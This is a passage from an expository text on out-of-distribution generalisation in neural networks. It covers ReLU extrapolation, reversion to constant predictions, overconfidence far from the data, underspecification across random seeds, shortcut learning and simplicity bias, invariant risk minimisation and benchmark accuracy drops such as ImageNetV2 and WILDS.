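The error is (x − 1)², which grows without limit. More examples from [−1, 1] would not reduce it, because they would only confirm that the slope at the edge is 2. More examples do reduce the error inside the range. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted x² on [−3, 3] with 12 ReLU units. Going from 5 examples to 150 cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mostly put the corners in better places.

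The tangent is an idealisation, but Hanin (2021) proved a similar result in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*. Many networks with one hidden layer pass through every data point. Hanin considered those with the smallest sum of squared weights, which a very weak penalty on the weights would favour, and showed that they all continue along the line through the last two points. If those points are at x = 0.9 and x = 1, the slope is 1.9 and the prediction at x = 10 is 18.1. Hanin leaves open whether gradient descent finds such a network.

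### Other activation functions

Sigmoid and tanh units approach a constant as their input becomes very large or very negative, so the output of a network with one hidden layer of them must eventually flatten out too. When Rocha and colleagues fitted x² on [−3, 3] with 64 sigmoid units, the output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

Networks that use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, usually diverge in both directions when fitted to a parabola. A single GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly flat on the other, but fitting a parabola normally takes units that face both ways. At x = 200, the GELU network's output was about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. In a wider check, 14 of 15 GELU networks diverged in both directions.

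These differences don't show up in the training error. In *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025), ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks all fitted two years of soil settlement with a typical error of 2 to 3 mm. All three failed when extended to ten years. The ReLU network kept rising in a straight line and predicted too much settlement, while the other two flattened out and predicted too little.

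A network can extrapolate correctly when its activation function resembles the target function. *Rational ANOVA Networks* (2026) builds networks from ratios of polynomials and tests them on 1/(1 + 25x²), which is also a ratio of polynomials. Trained on data from [−1, 1], these networks had a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷ both inside and outside that interval, while a ReLU network's error outside it was about 0.1. However, Xu and colleagues found that networks with the activation t² extrapolated quadratic functions well with two layers but not with four, because extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

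Training also has to find the right weights. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, tested the "snake" activation x + sin²(ax), which others had proposed for repeating signals. They trained one snake unit on data generated by another with a = 1, starting from values of a between 0.7 and 1.3. Only a small fraction of the runs ended at 1. The others got stuck at nearby values where any small change increased the loss. Training a population of simple networks worked better. Each network had its own guess p at the period and received the remainder of x after division by p.

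Changing the inputs can turn extrapolation into interpolation. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) replaces x with the pair (sin x, cos x), so every x, however large, maps to a point on a circle that the training data already covers. This works only if the target function is periodic, which the data may not be enough to establish. Between −π and π, for example, the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial differ by less than 0.01, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. Choosing the inputs in effect means choosing between these two continuations.

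### When the continuation is right

If the target is linear, a straight line is the correct continuation, but the network's line will match the target only if the data covers enough directions. Xu and colleagues proved that, for a target β·x and the same kind of idealised network, the network converges to the target everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training support contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, such as a box around the origin.

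Extrapolation depends on which directions the training data covers. For example, if the target is y = x and all training inputs are positive, the function max(0, x) fits them perfectly but outputs 0 for every negative x. In the experiments, restricting some inputs to one sign, or holding one input constant, made the extrapolation error much larger. Training photographs that show camels only in deserts similarly lack examples of camels in other settings.

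A ReLU network can also extrapolate targets made of a few straight pieces. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which the network extrapolates with essentially no error if the training interval includes the corner at 0. It can't reproduce corners outside the data, so a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth would not produce the other 47.

Many useful functions are not linear but consist of linear steps joined by some simple operation. One is the length of the shortest route through a road network. The Bellman–Ford algorithm starts with distance 0 at the source and repeatedly updates every junction u from its neighbours v:

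$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\left[d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\right],$$

where w(v, u) is the length of the road between them. A graph neural network has a similar structure. A small network processes each neighbour, and an aggregation step combines the results. If the aggregation takes the minimum, the small network only has to learn an addition, which is linear. If the aggregation adds the results up, which is more common, the small network has to imitate the minimum, and this is the kind of non-linear function that it won't extrapolate. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks that took the minimum did much better on graphs unlike the training graphs.

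*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a guarantee. The training loss includes a penalty for every non-zero weight. If a network that takes minimums gets close enough to the lowest possible loss on a particular small set of graphs, it must carry out Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size, up to a small proportional error. The penalty excludes more complicated ways of fitting the small graphs, much as the limit on features excluded the XOR rule for cats and dogs.

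They then trained a network by gradient descent on small graphs, mostly chains of a few nodes, with a penalty on the size of the weights. These are the average relative errors of that network, and of one trained without the penalty, on much larger random graphs. "Repeated" means they applied the network three times in a row to find longer paths.

| Nodes | With penalty | Without penalty | With penalty, repeated | Without penalty, repeated |
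|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36% | 2.0% | 0.22% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.35% | 1.8% | 0.41% | 9.5% |

The inputs can also supply the missing operation. For bodies moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network the mass of each other body times its displacement, divided by the cube of its distance. The network already had the masses and positions, so this added no information, but it left only linear steps to learn. Predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances improved. However, someone has to know most of the solution beforehand.

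### How far a smooth function can be continued

Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes the process behind the data exactly. This condition seems too strong, because Adcock and colleagues proved guarantees for approximations of very smooth (holomorphic) functions.

How far outside the training range these guarantees reach is a matter of stability. A polynomial of degree 10 can stay within 0.001 of zero on [−1, 1] and still reach 262 at x = 2, so a tiny error inside the range can become an enormous one outside it. The growth depends on ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω² − 1), where ω is how far out the test inputs go. If every input lies in [−1, 1] during training and in [−ω, ω] afterwards, Adcock and colleagues require

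$$\left(\zeta(\omega)^{2/p-1} - 1\right)\sum_i b_i < \varepsilon.$$

Here b_i is larger the less smoothly the function depends on input i, ε is a fixed allowance, and p is a number between 0 and 1. The b_i must also fall off fast enough from one input to the next. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error then falls like m^(1−1/p) with m noise-free examples, or 1/m when p = 1/2. Stretching the range by a tenth requires the b_i to sum to less than ε/2.8, and doubling it requires a sum less than ε/51. The range can be much wider for later inputs if they matter less and less, which Adcock and colleagues call a "blessing of high dimensionality".

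The theorem covers polynomials and a family of tanh networks that approximate them, and it assumes that training finds the best fit. It does not guarantee that an ordinary network will extrapolate a smooth function. For example, a parabola is smooth, but a ReLU network trained on one continues in a straight line beyond the range of its data.

### Reversion to the best constant guess

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern in networks with many inputs. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often moved towards the best constant guess, which is the single output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. This is the average label for squared error and the share of each class in the training data for cross-entropy, so a pneumonia classifier from Mount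 Sinai that behaved this way would give any sufficiently strange image a pneumonia probability of about 34%.

The study used eight datasets, with shifts that included noisy photographs, sketches in place of photographs, skin images from other countries, blurred faces and product reviews by new users. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the best constant. This pattern appeared under three loss functions and in both convolutional networks and transformers. The evidence from reviews is weaker because the shifted set contained only reviews that the model had misclassified, and this selection may itself favour low-confidence outputs.

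Kang and colleagues attribute the effect to signals shrinking inside the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds biases b. Training aligns W with the directions of the training inputs' features. The features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with these directions, so Wφ is smaller, and the signal shrinks further over the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the biases, which are the same for every input. When the researchers set the signal to zero near the end of trained networks, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant.

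They also report two exceptions:

- In a digit classifier, adversarial images, which someone alters deliberately to cause mistakes, produced larger internal features than normal images. The outputs moved away from the best constant.
- A network that estimated age from faces reverted when the images were blurred, but not when they contained scattered noisy pixels. It predicted higher ages for noisier images, possibly because it treated rough texture as wrinkles.

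*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives a similar collapse for tabular foundation models, which predict a label for a new table row by comparing it with labelled rows in their input. If a new row is so far from the labelled rows that the model weights them all about equally, the model outputs an average that no longer depends on the new row, so every distant row gets the same prediction.

Developers can use reversion by choosing what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues considered a ten-class task that scores 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. For a network that predicts these scores, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each label (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4) and 0 for declining. As the images became less like the training data, this network declined more often, whereas an ordinary classifier almost never did.

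### How both patterns can hold

A ReLU network without biases shows how the two findings fit together. Multiplying its input by a positive number t multiplies every later value by t as well, so

$$f(tv) = t\,f(v).$$

The output is a straight line in t with slope f(v). The theorem by Xu and colleagues describes the output as t grows, while the finding by Kang and colleagues is largely about changes in v. If v is unlike the training inputs, f(v) may be close to zero, which makes the line almost flat. Biases add a constant, so the output ends up near that constant instead of zero.

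With only one input variable, the only directions are positive and negative, and the training data usually covers both, so leaving the range means increasing t. An image has thousands of pixels, each with a fixed minimum and maximum value, so t can't grow much, but blurring or rotating the image changes its direction.

Rocha and colleagues also point to normalisation layers, which keep internal values at a standard scale. These layers limit how far an output can go, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with and without them. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying all the values by ten leaves the result unchanged. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single such layer keeps an infinitely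 wide network's expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit.

They also tested this on real proteins, training networks on small ones and predicting a structural measurement for larger ones. On small proteins, R² was about 0.6 with or without the layer. On larger ones, it was 0.50 with the layer and 0.31 without. Ziomek and colleagues note that a bounded output can still be wrong, for instance when a linear trend continues beyond the training data. Rocha and colleagues consider a wrong but plausible constant more dangerous in some respects than a number that is obviously too large, because it arouses less suspicion.

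### Why confidence far from the data can be high or low

A classifier usually computes one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If an input is α times a fixed vector and one of two classes leads by 0.5α, that class's probability is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. In a ReLU network, once α is large enough, the scores change linearly with α, generally at different rates, so one class's probability tends to 100% as α grows. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that this happens for almost every direction of the fixed vector.

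If the internal signal shrinks instead, the scores approach the values that the biases alone produce, and the probabilities approach the class shares in the training data, or 10% each for ten equally common classes. A classifier can therefore be very confident about an image that is far too bright and unsure about one full of noise. Adversarial images produce high confidence without any extreme pixel values.

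A partial remedy is to treat the weights as uncertain and average over plausible values. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) shows that doing this for only the last layer is enough to control confidence far from the data. One class's lead still grows in proportion to α, but so does the uncertainty about that lead. Because the probability depends on the ratio of the two, it levels off below 100%, though not necessarily at an even split, as *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out. For images, whose pixel values have fixed limits, Hein and colleagues instead trained the classifier to give low confidence far from the data. This worked well and left accuracy on the original task about the same.

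## Which of several fitting rules a network learns

Gradient descent can usually reach many different solutions from the same data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many functions that do about equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. The XOR rule for cats and dogs was one such function, built by hand, but ordinary training also produces them unintentionally.

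Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Let β be the daily rate at which an infected person passes on the disease while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D individually. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a rate of 0.2 a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. But in the standard equations, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD, which is 30% for the first pair and 4.5% for the second. The pair a computer finds depends on where its search begins.

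### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Neural network training also starts from arbitrary weights. The random seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator, typically determines these weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, 50 times on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also further trained BiT, a larger network that had already learned from a much bigger image collection, on ImageNet 30 times from different starting values. They tested all the networks on degraded copies of ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

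| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, accuracy varied about 24 times as much between runs on pixelated photographs as on standard ones. Accuracy on the standard test was only weakly correlated with accuracy on the degraded images, so it was not a useful guide to which runs would do better on them. On ObjectNet, the runs had similar average accuracy but often gave different answers. Two ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the standard photographs from the same categories.

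McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a much wider spread on a language task. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT, which means they trained it further on examples of a specific task, in this case deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

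A copy that scores 0% accepts every swapped sentence, as it would if its rule were that one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words. This rule often works on ordinary examples, such as inferring "She turned to him" from "Finally she turned back to him". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study of the 100 copies. Those that handled word order fairly well and those that used something like word overlap lay in separate basins of the loss landscape, with higher loss at the weights in between. Further training would therefore be unlikely to turn one kind into the other. Even the best copy was only moderately better than guessing on the swapped sentences, so chance does not fully explain the failures.

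D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in systems closer to practical use. They fine-tuned ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease from different starting weights, and the AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training. In genetics, they built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure by choosing differently among gene variants that nearly always occur together. The predictors did about equally well on British test subjects, but their ranking on those subjects correlated only weakly (0.135) with their ranking on non-British subjects.

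### A background that is right 95% of the time

Suppose that 95 of 100 training photographs show a camel on sand or a cow on grass, and the other five show a camel on grass or a cow on sand. The rule "sand means camel, grass means cow" scores 95% on them. If 95 of 100 test photographs have the unusual combinations instead, the same rule scores 5%. A rule that identifies the animal itself scores 100% on both sets. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in general, the error of such a background rule is exactly the share of images in which background and label disagree.

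The five exceptions in the training set are evidence against this shortcut, but they may not be enough to stop a network from learning it. A network can get a perfect training score by following the background and memorising the exceptions. The only sign of the problem on held-out images from the training distribution would be an accuracy of 95% instead of 100%, and a developer who doesn't know that 100% is possible might be satisfied with that.

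The animal may also be hard to make out. Suppose the visible signs of the animal are right 90% of the time, and that their errors are independent of the background's. When the two conflict, the odds favour the background by

$$\frac{0.95/0.05}{0.90/0.10} = \frac{19}{9} \approx 2.1.$$

The most accurate rule for the training distribution then always follows the background. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification. They mention a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so even the best classifier for that data would use the ink. A structural failure should appear in every training run, whereas underspecification makes the runs differ.

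Zhou and colleagues trained a network on photographs of birds in which 95% of the waterbirds were over water and 95% of the landbirds were over land. When they tested it on birds with the opposite background, it correctly classified 57% of the landbirds and 11% of the waterbirds. It failed this badly even though one training image in twenty contradicted the shortcut of judging a bird by its background. The figures don't carry over directly to ordinary training, because Zhou and colleagues used an unusual training objective, maximal coding rate reduction, which compresses each class and spreads the classes apart.

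### Simplicity bias

When several features predict the label, networks trained by gradient descent tend to use the simplest one. Shah and colleagues showed this with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). In one dataset, a single cut-off on one coordinate separates the two classes, while on several other coordinates the classes alternate in five bands. They counted a coordinate as simpler if a classifier using it alone needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best possible accuracy.

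After training, they randomised the simple coordinate in the test inputs, and the AUC fell to 0.5, the level of random guessing. When they randomised all the banded coordinates instead, it stayed at 1.0. The networks had learned nothing usable from the bands, although the bands also predicted the label. The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and with more banded coordinates. Such a network fails if the simple coordinate stops predicting the label, even when the bands still predict it.

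Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that these demonstrations used wholly or partly artificial data because "feature" had no general definition. They define the term for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have the bias. A preference for simple functions is a common explanation of why networks generalise well. But *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that this preference can do harm even when every group is equally common in the training data and there is no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others.

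A medical example suggests that the effect is not confined to artificial data. Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Failure*, trained networks to find tumours in images of prostate tissue. One set of images showed stained tissue in ordinary colour. The other showed the same tissue, recorded in ten bands of infrared light, which carry more chemical information. Test accuracy was 83.9% with the stained images and only 76.4% with the infrared ones. (The confidence intervals overlap slightly for accuracy, but not for AUC.)

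The infrared images did contain the necessary information. When the researchers used another network to convert them into artificial stained images, a classifier trained on the result reached 83.2%. They then averaged away all spatial detail, leaving one spectrum per image. The infrared classifier's score fell by less than half a percentage point, while the stained-tissue classifier's fell by more than 20. The average spectrum was apparently enough to reduce the loss quickly, and what the network learned about the arrangement of the tissue improved only its training score. Without the stained images for comparison, the infrared classifier's 76.4% might have looked acceptable.

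### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

Simplicity is not the only thing that favours a shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied linear classifiers in cases where the reliable features are sufficient to separate the classes. Let y be +1 for a camel and −1 for a cow, let x be a list of numbers describing the animal, and let b be +1 for sand and −1 for grass. The classifier computes the score w·x + sb and answers "camel" if it is positive. Among all weights that satisfy

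$$y\,(w\cdot x + s\,b) \ge 1$$

for every training image, take those with the smallest total square, ‖w‖² + s². This is the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches in the long run on such data.

With s = 0, the animal features have to do all the work. Call the smallest weights that achieve this v_all. With s = 1, the background already supplies the required score for the 95 typical images, so w only has to avoid reducing it. For the five exceptions the background contributes −1, so w must contribute at least 2. Let v_few be the smallest weights that give the exceptions at least 1 and every other image at least 0. Then w = 2v_few meets all the conditions, and using the background is cheaper if

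$$4\lVert v_{\text{few}}\rVert^2 + 1 < \lVert v_{\text{all}}\rVert^2.$$

Suppose x is a single number that always equals y. Then both norms are 1 and the inequality becomes 5 < 1, which is false, so the classifier ignores the background. At the other extreme, suppose the animals look so different from each other that every image needs its own adjustment to the weights, and each adjustment adds 1 to the squared norm. Then ‖v_all‖² is 100 and ‖v_few‖² is 5. The inequality becomes 21 < 100, which is true, so the classifier gives the background a large weight and treats the exceptions individually. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. They prove that the weight on the shortcut must be large when ‖v_few‖ is tiny compared with ‖v_all‖, and small when the two are nearly equal.

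Training time also affects how much the background influences the output. In the clean case, the first step of gradient descent from zero gives the background 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 times as much weight as the animal. With the cross-entropy loss, the background's weight settles near ½ ln 19, or about 1.5. The animal's weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the background loses influence very slowly.

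### Features that have nothing to do with the label

Shortcuts depend on a correlation between a feature and the label, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show in *Feature Contamination* that networks can also learn features uncorrelated with the label. Suppose dogs and cats appear on grass equally often, so grass doesn't help tell them apart. For a hidden unit whose output raises the score for "dog", gradient descent adds a multiple of each dog image to the unit's weights and subtracts a multiple of each cat image. If the unit is linear, the contributions of grass from the dog and cat images cancel out on average.

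A ReLU unit gets no update from images for which its output is zero. As it becomes a dog detector, it is active mostly on dogs, so it ends up with a positive weight on grass, because training raises that weight on the dog images and hardly lowers it on the cat images. If the background changes so that the grass input turns negative, the unit's total input can fall below zero, and it outputs zero even though the picture contains a dog.

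Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, this happens in a two-layer ReLU network even with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, and that it doesn't happen in linear networks. Their test distribution is harsh, since the background features all switch from positive to negative. Still, the result means that removing every misleading correlation from a dataset would not necessarily make a network ignore the background.

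### Shape and texture

One possible shortcut that researchers have studied in detail is recognising objects by their surface texture instead of their overall shape. In 2018, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reported that networks could use short pieces of edge and how neighbouring pieces relate, but did not appear to represent the overall shape at all. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* describes tests with images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Four networks tended to name the object the texture came from. In that article, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte explained that many more pixels carry texture than outline, and that a network's first layers detect local features anyway. Texture is therefore easy for such a network to learn, which fits the experiments on simplicity bias.

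The gap between networks and people remained in 2026. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* also used images with conflicting shape and texture. Five of the best networks named the shape correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, while people named the shape correctly in 87%. The tasks differed, because the researchers told people which of the two to name. But even the sum of the networks' two figures, 62%, is well below the human score for shape alone.

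In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues published a larger comparison in the journal *iScience*, which Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes. They took 240 images from 48 everyday categories and altered them in several ways:

- black silhouettes, which keep only the overall shape;
- patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline;
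- many small copies of an object that fill the picture, which keep the details but destroy the outline.

The team tested more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. None reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

Broken outlines are also difficult for networks. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that the vast majority of more than 1,000 networks failed when an object's outline was fragmented. Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) describe a test of this kind in *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, with 50 people, 1,038 networks and 12 categories, including bananas and shovels.

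These failures are harder to interpret. Silhouettes and fragmented drawings are OOD for a network trained mainly on photographs, so a low score does not prove that the network used texture on photographs. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the usual account, using experiments that suppress features in a controlled way instead of setting shape against texture. It also finds that networks trained on images together with text come closest to human behaviour, and that networks for medical and satellite images depend on different features from networks for everyday photographs.

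*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests how sensitive networks are to the arrangement of an object's parts, using pairs of images in which the same pieces form different objects. The networks' scores varied considerably and predicted how well they coped with noise and how much they used the object instead of the background. Training can also make a large difference. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report that networks trained on sequences of views, along with information about the camera's movement, matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional shape. The experiments did not use silhouettes, but the results make it hard to argue that neural networks cannot perceive shape.

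### Features that stay predictive across environments

If a shortcut works in some places and not in others, training data from several places should help to expose it. In 2019, Arjovsky and co-authors turned this idea into invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Suppose the data comes from several environments e, such as different hospitals or countries, and R_e is the average loss in environment e. The network has two parts: Φ turns an input into features, and w turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for

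$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{such that}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w}\, R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The condition requires the same w to be the best possible in every training environment. Because this is hard to optimise directly, the practical version multiplies the network's output by a scale factor, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to that factor. The penalty is zero if slightly rescaling the output would not reduce the loss in any environment.

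Suppose camels appear on sand and cows on grass in 95% of the photographs from one country and 80% of those from another. With cross-entropy loss, the best weight for the background is the log-odds that it is right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 in the first country and ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39 in the second. The condition rules out the background because no single weight is best in both countries. If the animal's features are right 90% of the time in both, their best weight is ln 9 ≈ 2.20 in each, and the condition allows them. But the background would also pass if it were right 95% of the time in both countries, because the method can only detect a shortcut whose reliability varies between the training environments.

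The definition of "best" also matters. If R_e were the share of wrong answers, "follow the background" would be the best use of the background in both countries, even though its reliability differs. Zhou and colleagues prove a related result for their coding objective. They added the requirement that the same solution be optimal in every environment, and found that features based entirely on the background could still meet it. When the correlation reversed, the classifier could be wrong on almost every test image. This result applies to their objective combined with that requirement, and doesn't prove that IRM fails with its usual loss.

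The best-known practical test of such methods is DomainBed, introduced by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. It uses each method to train a network on several kinds of images, such as photographs and paintings, then tests the network on a kind left out of training. Zhang and colleagues, summarising this and another large comparison, report that no method had a significant advantage over ordinary training when the conditions were fair. They add that some methods meant to find invariant features can learn features that aren't truly invariant.

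To test whether a better training objective would help, Zhang and colleagues trained networks to copy good features. The teachers were large pretrained networks such as CLIP, which learned from images and their captions and handles distribution shift unusually well. Each student had the same design as its teacher but started from random weights, and it learned to reproduce the teacher's features on the training images. They then trained one linear classifier on the teacher's features and another on the student's.

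On familiar images, the students did about as well as their teachers. On shifted versions of ImageNet, they closed only about half of the gap between ordinary networks and the teachers, and they did even worse on wildlife photographs and a collection of several image styles. Zhang and colleagues argue that misleading correlations in the teacher's features can't explain the students' shortfall, since these should affect teacher and student alike. They attribute it to feature contamination. Underspecification also seems sufficient to explain it, because many functions match the teacher on the training images and differ elsewhere.

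Work from 2026 gives little reason to think anyone has found a general remedy. Zhou and colleagues describe IRM and its relatives as widely successful, which is hard to reconcile with the DomainBed results. Oh and colleagues tried a wide range of methods for making networks more robust, including recent ones, on their infrared images, but the failure persisted. They suspect that researchers have designed and selected these methods for everyday photographs, where the features that are easy to learn differ from those in infrared images.

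A more modest aim is to recognise which of several well-fitting networks will generalise. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests for each behaviour that an application requires, because a standard test set doesn't distinguish between the candidates. These tests only cover shifts that someone has thought of. *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry* instead looks for warning signs in how networks represent their training data internally. Across many designs and training methods, networks that compressed the images of each object into fewer dimensions tended to do worse on new classes of images. Conventional measures did not predict this reliably.

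## How much accuracy falls on new data, and what broader training changes

A network that relies on a shortcut loses accuracy where the shortcut stops working. Researchers began measuring such losses systematically by testing networks on a second test set made in the same way as the first, which was about the mildest change they could arrange.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure used to collect ImageNet's test images. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid crowd workers to pick out those that showed the right object, using the original instructions. They drew 10,000 images that workers had selected about as often as the original ones. They then tested networks from a decade of research on these images.

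Every network was less accurate on the new data. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When each network could make five guesses per image, the best result fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points.

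Chance can't explain losses this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Another suspect was the overuse of test sets that Castro and colleagues warned about. Researchers had been comparing networks on the same ImageNet images for almost ten years, and might have tuned them to those images. In that case, the newest networks should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones. The fitted relationship was

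$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%,$$

so each point gained on the original test set brought slightly more than a point on the new one. Tuning could still have cost every network the same amount, but Recht and colleagues consider it more likely that the new images come from a slightly different distribution, despite their efforts.

Recht and colleagues also showed that a small change in how test images are chosen can change accuracy a lot. On average, 73% of the workers who saw an image in the new test set had selected it. In another version, made from the images that workers selected most often, the average was 93%, and the networks scored 2 points above their original accuracy instead of 12 points below it. Both versions had correct labels and came from the same pool of photographs. Selection rates don't explain the original drop, because the rate for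 the old test images was nearly the same as for the new ones (71%). Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people annotated the two sets. These differences seem to matter less to people, whose average accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not change significantly.

### Shifts that occur in use

For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with experts in several fields to collect ten datasets with shifts that arise in real applications. In most of them, the test data comes from hospitals, cameras, places or users that are absent from the training data. In others, the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The table gives accuracies for six of the datasets.

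| Task | What changes | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | New hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Finding ears of wheat in photographs | New places and times | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Identifying altered genes from cell images | New experimental batches | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
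| Completing computer code | New codebases | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Recognising toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2% | 56.0% |

A model may be less accurate in new conditions partly because the task is harder there. Wheat ears, for example, may be harder to find where wheat grows more densely, even for a model trained there. For the wheat, cell and satellite images, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the new conditions, and tested both models on the new conditions. The difference between the two models is then due to the training data. For tissue images, they compared accuracy at the new hospital with accuracy on fresh images from the old ones, so that drop may partly reflect harder images at the new hospital.

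Comparing training accuracy with test accuracy would also include the drop that occurs on new data from the same source. The prostate tumour classifiers of Oh and colleagues were about 6 points less accurate on other patients' images than on training images for stained tissue, and about 11 points less accurate for infrared, with no change of hospital.

Accuracy also falls more on the WILDS datasets than it does on average across real shifts, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large drops. They left out other real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including some in object recognition for self-driving cars and in restaurant reviews.

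Special training methods mostly did not help, as on DomainBed. Invariant risk minimisation reached 64.2% accuracy on tissue from the new hospital, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training. The exception was toxic comments, where the special methods improved accuracy for the worst group but did not close the gap.

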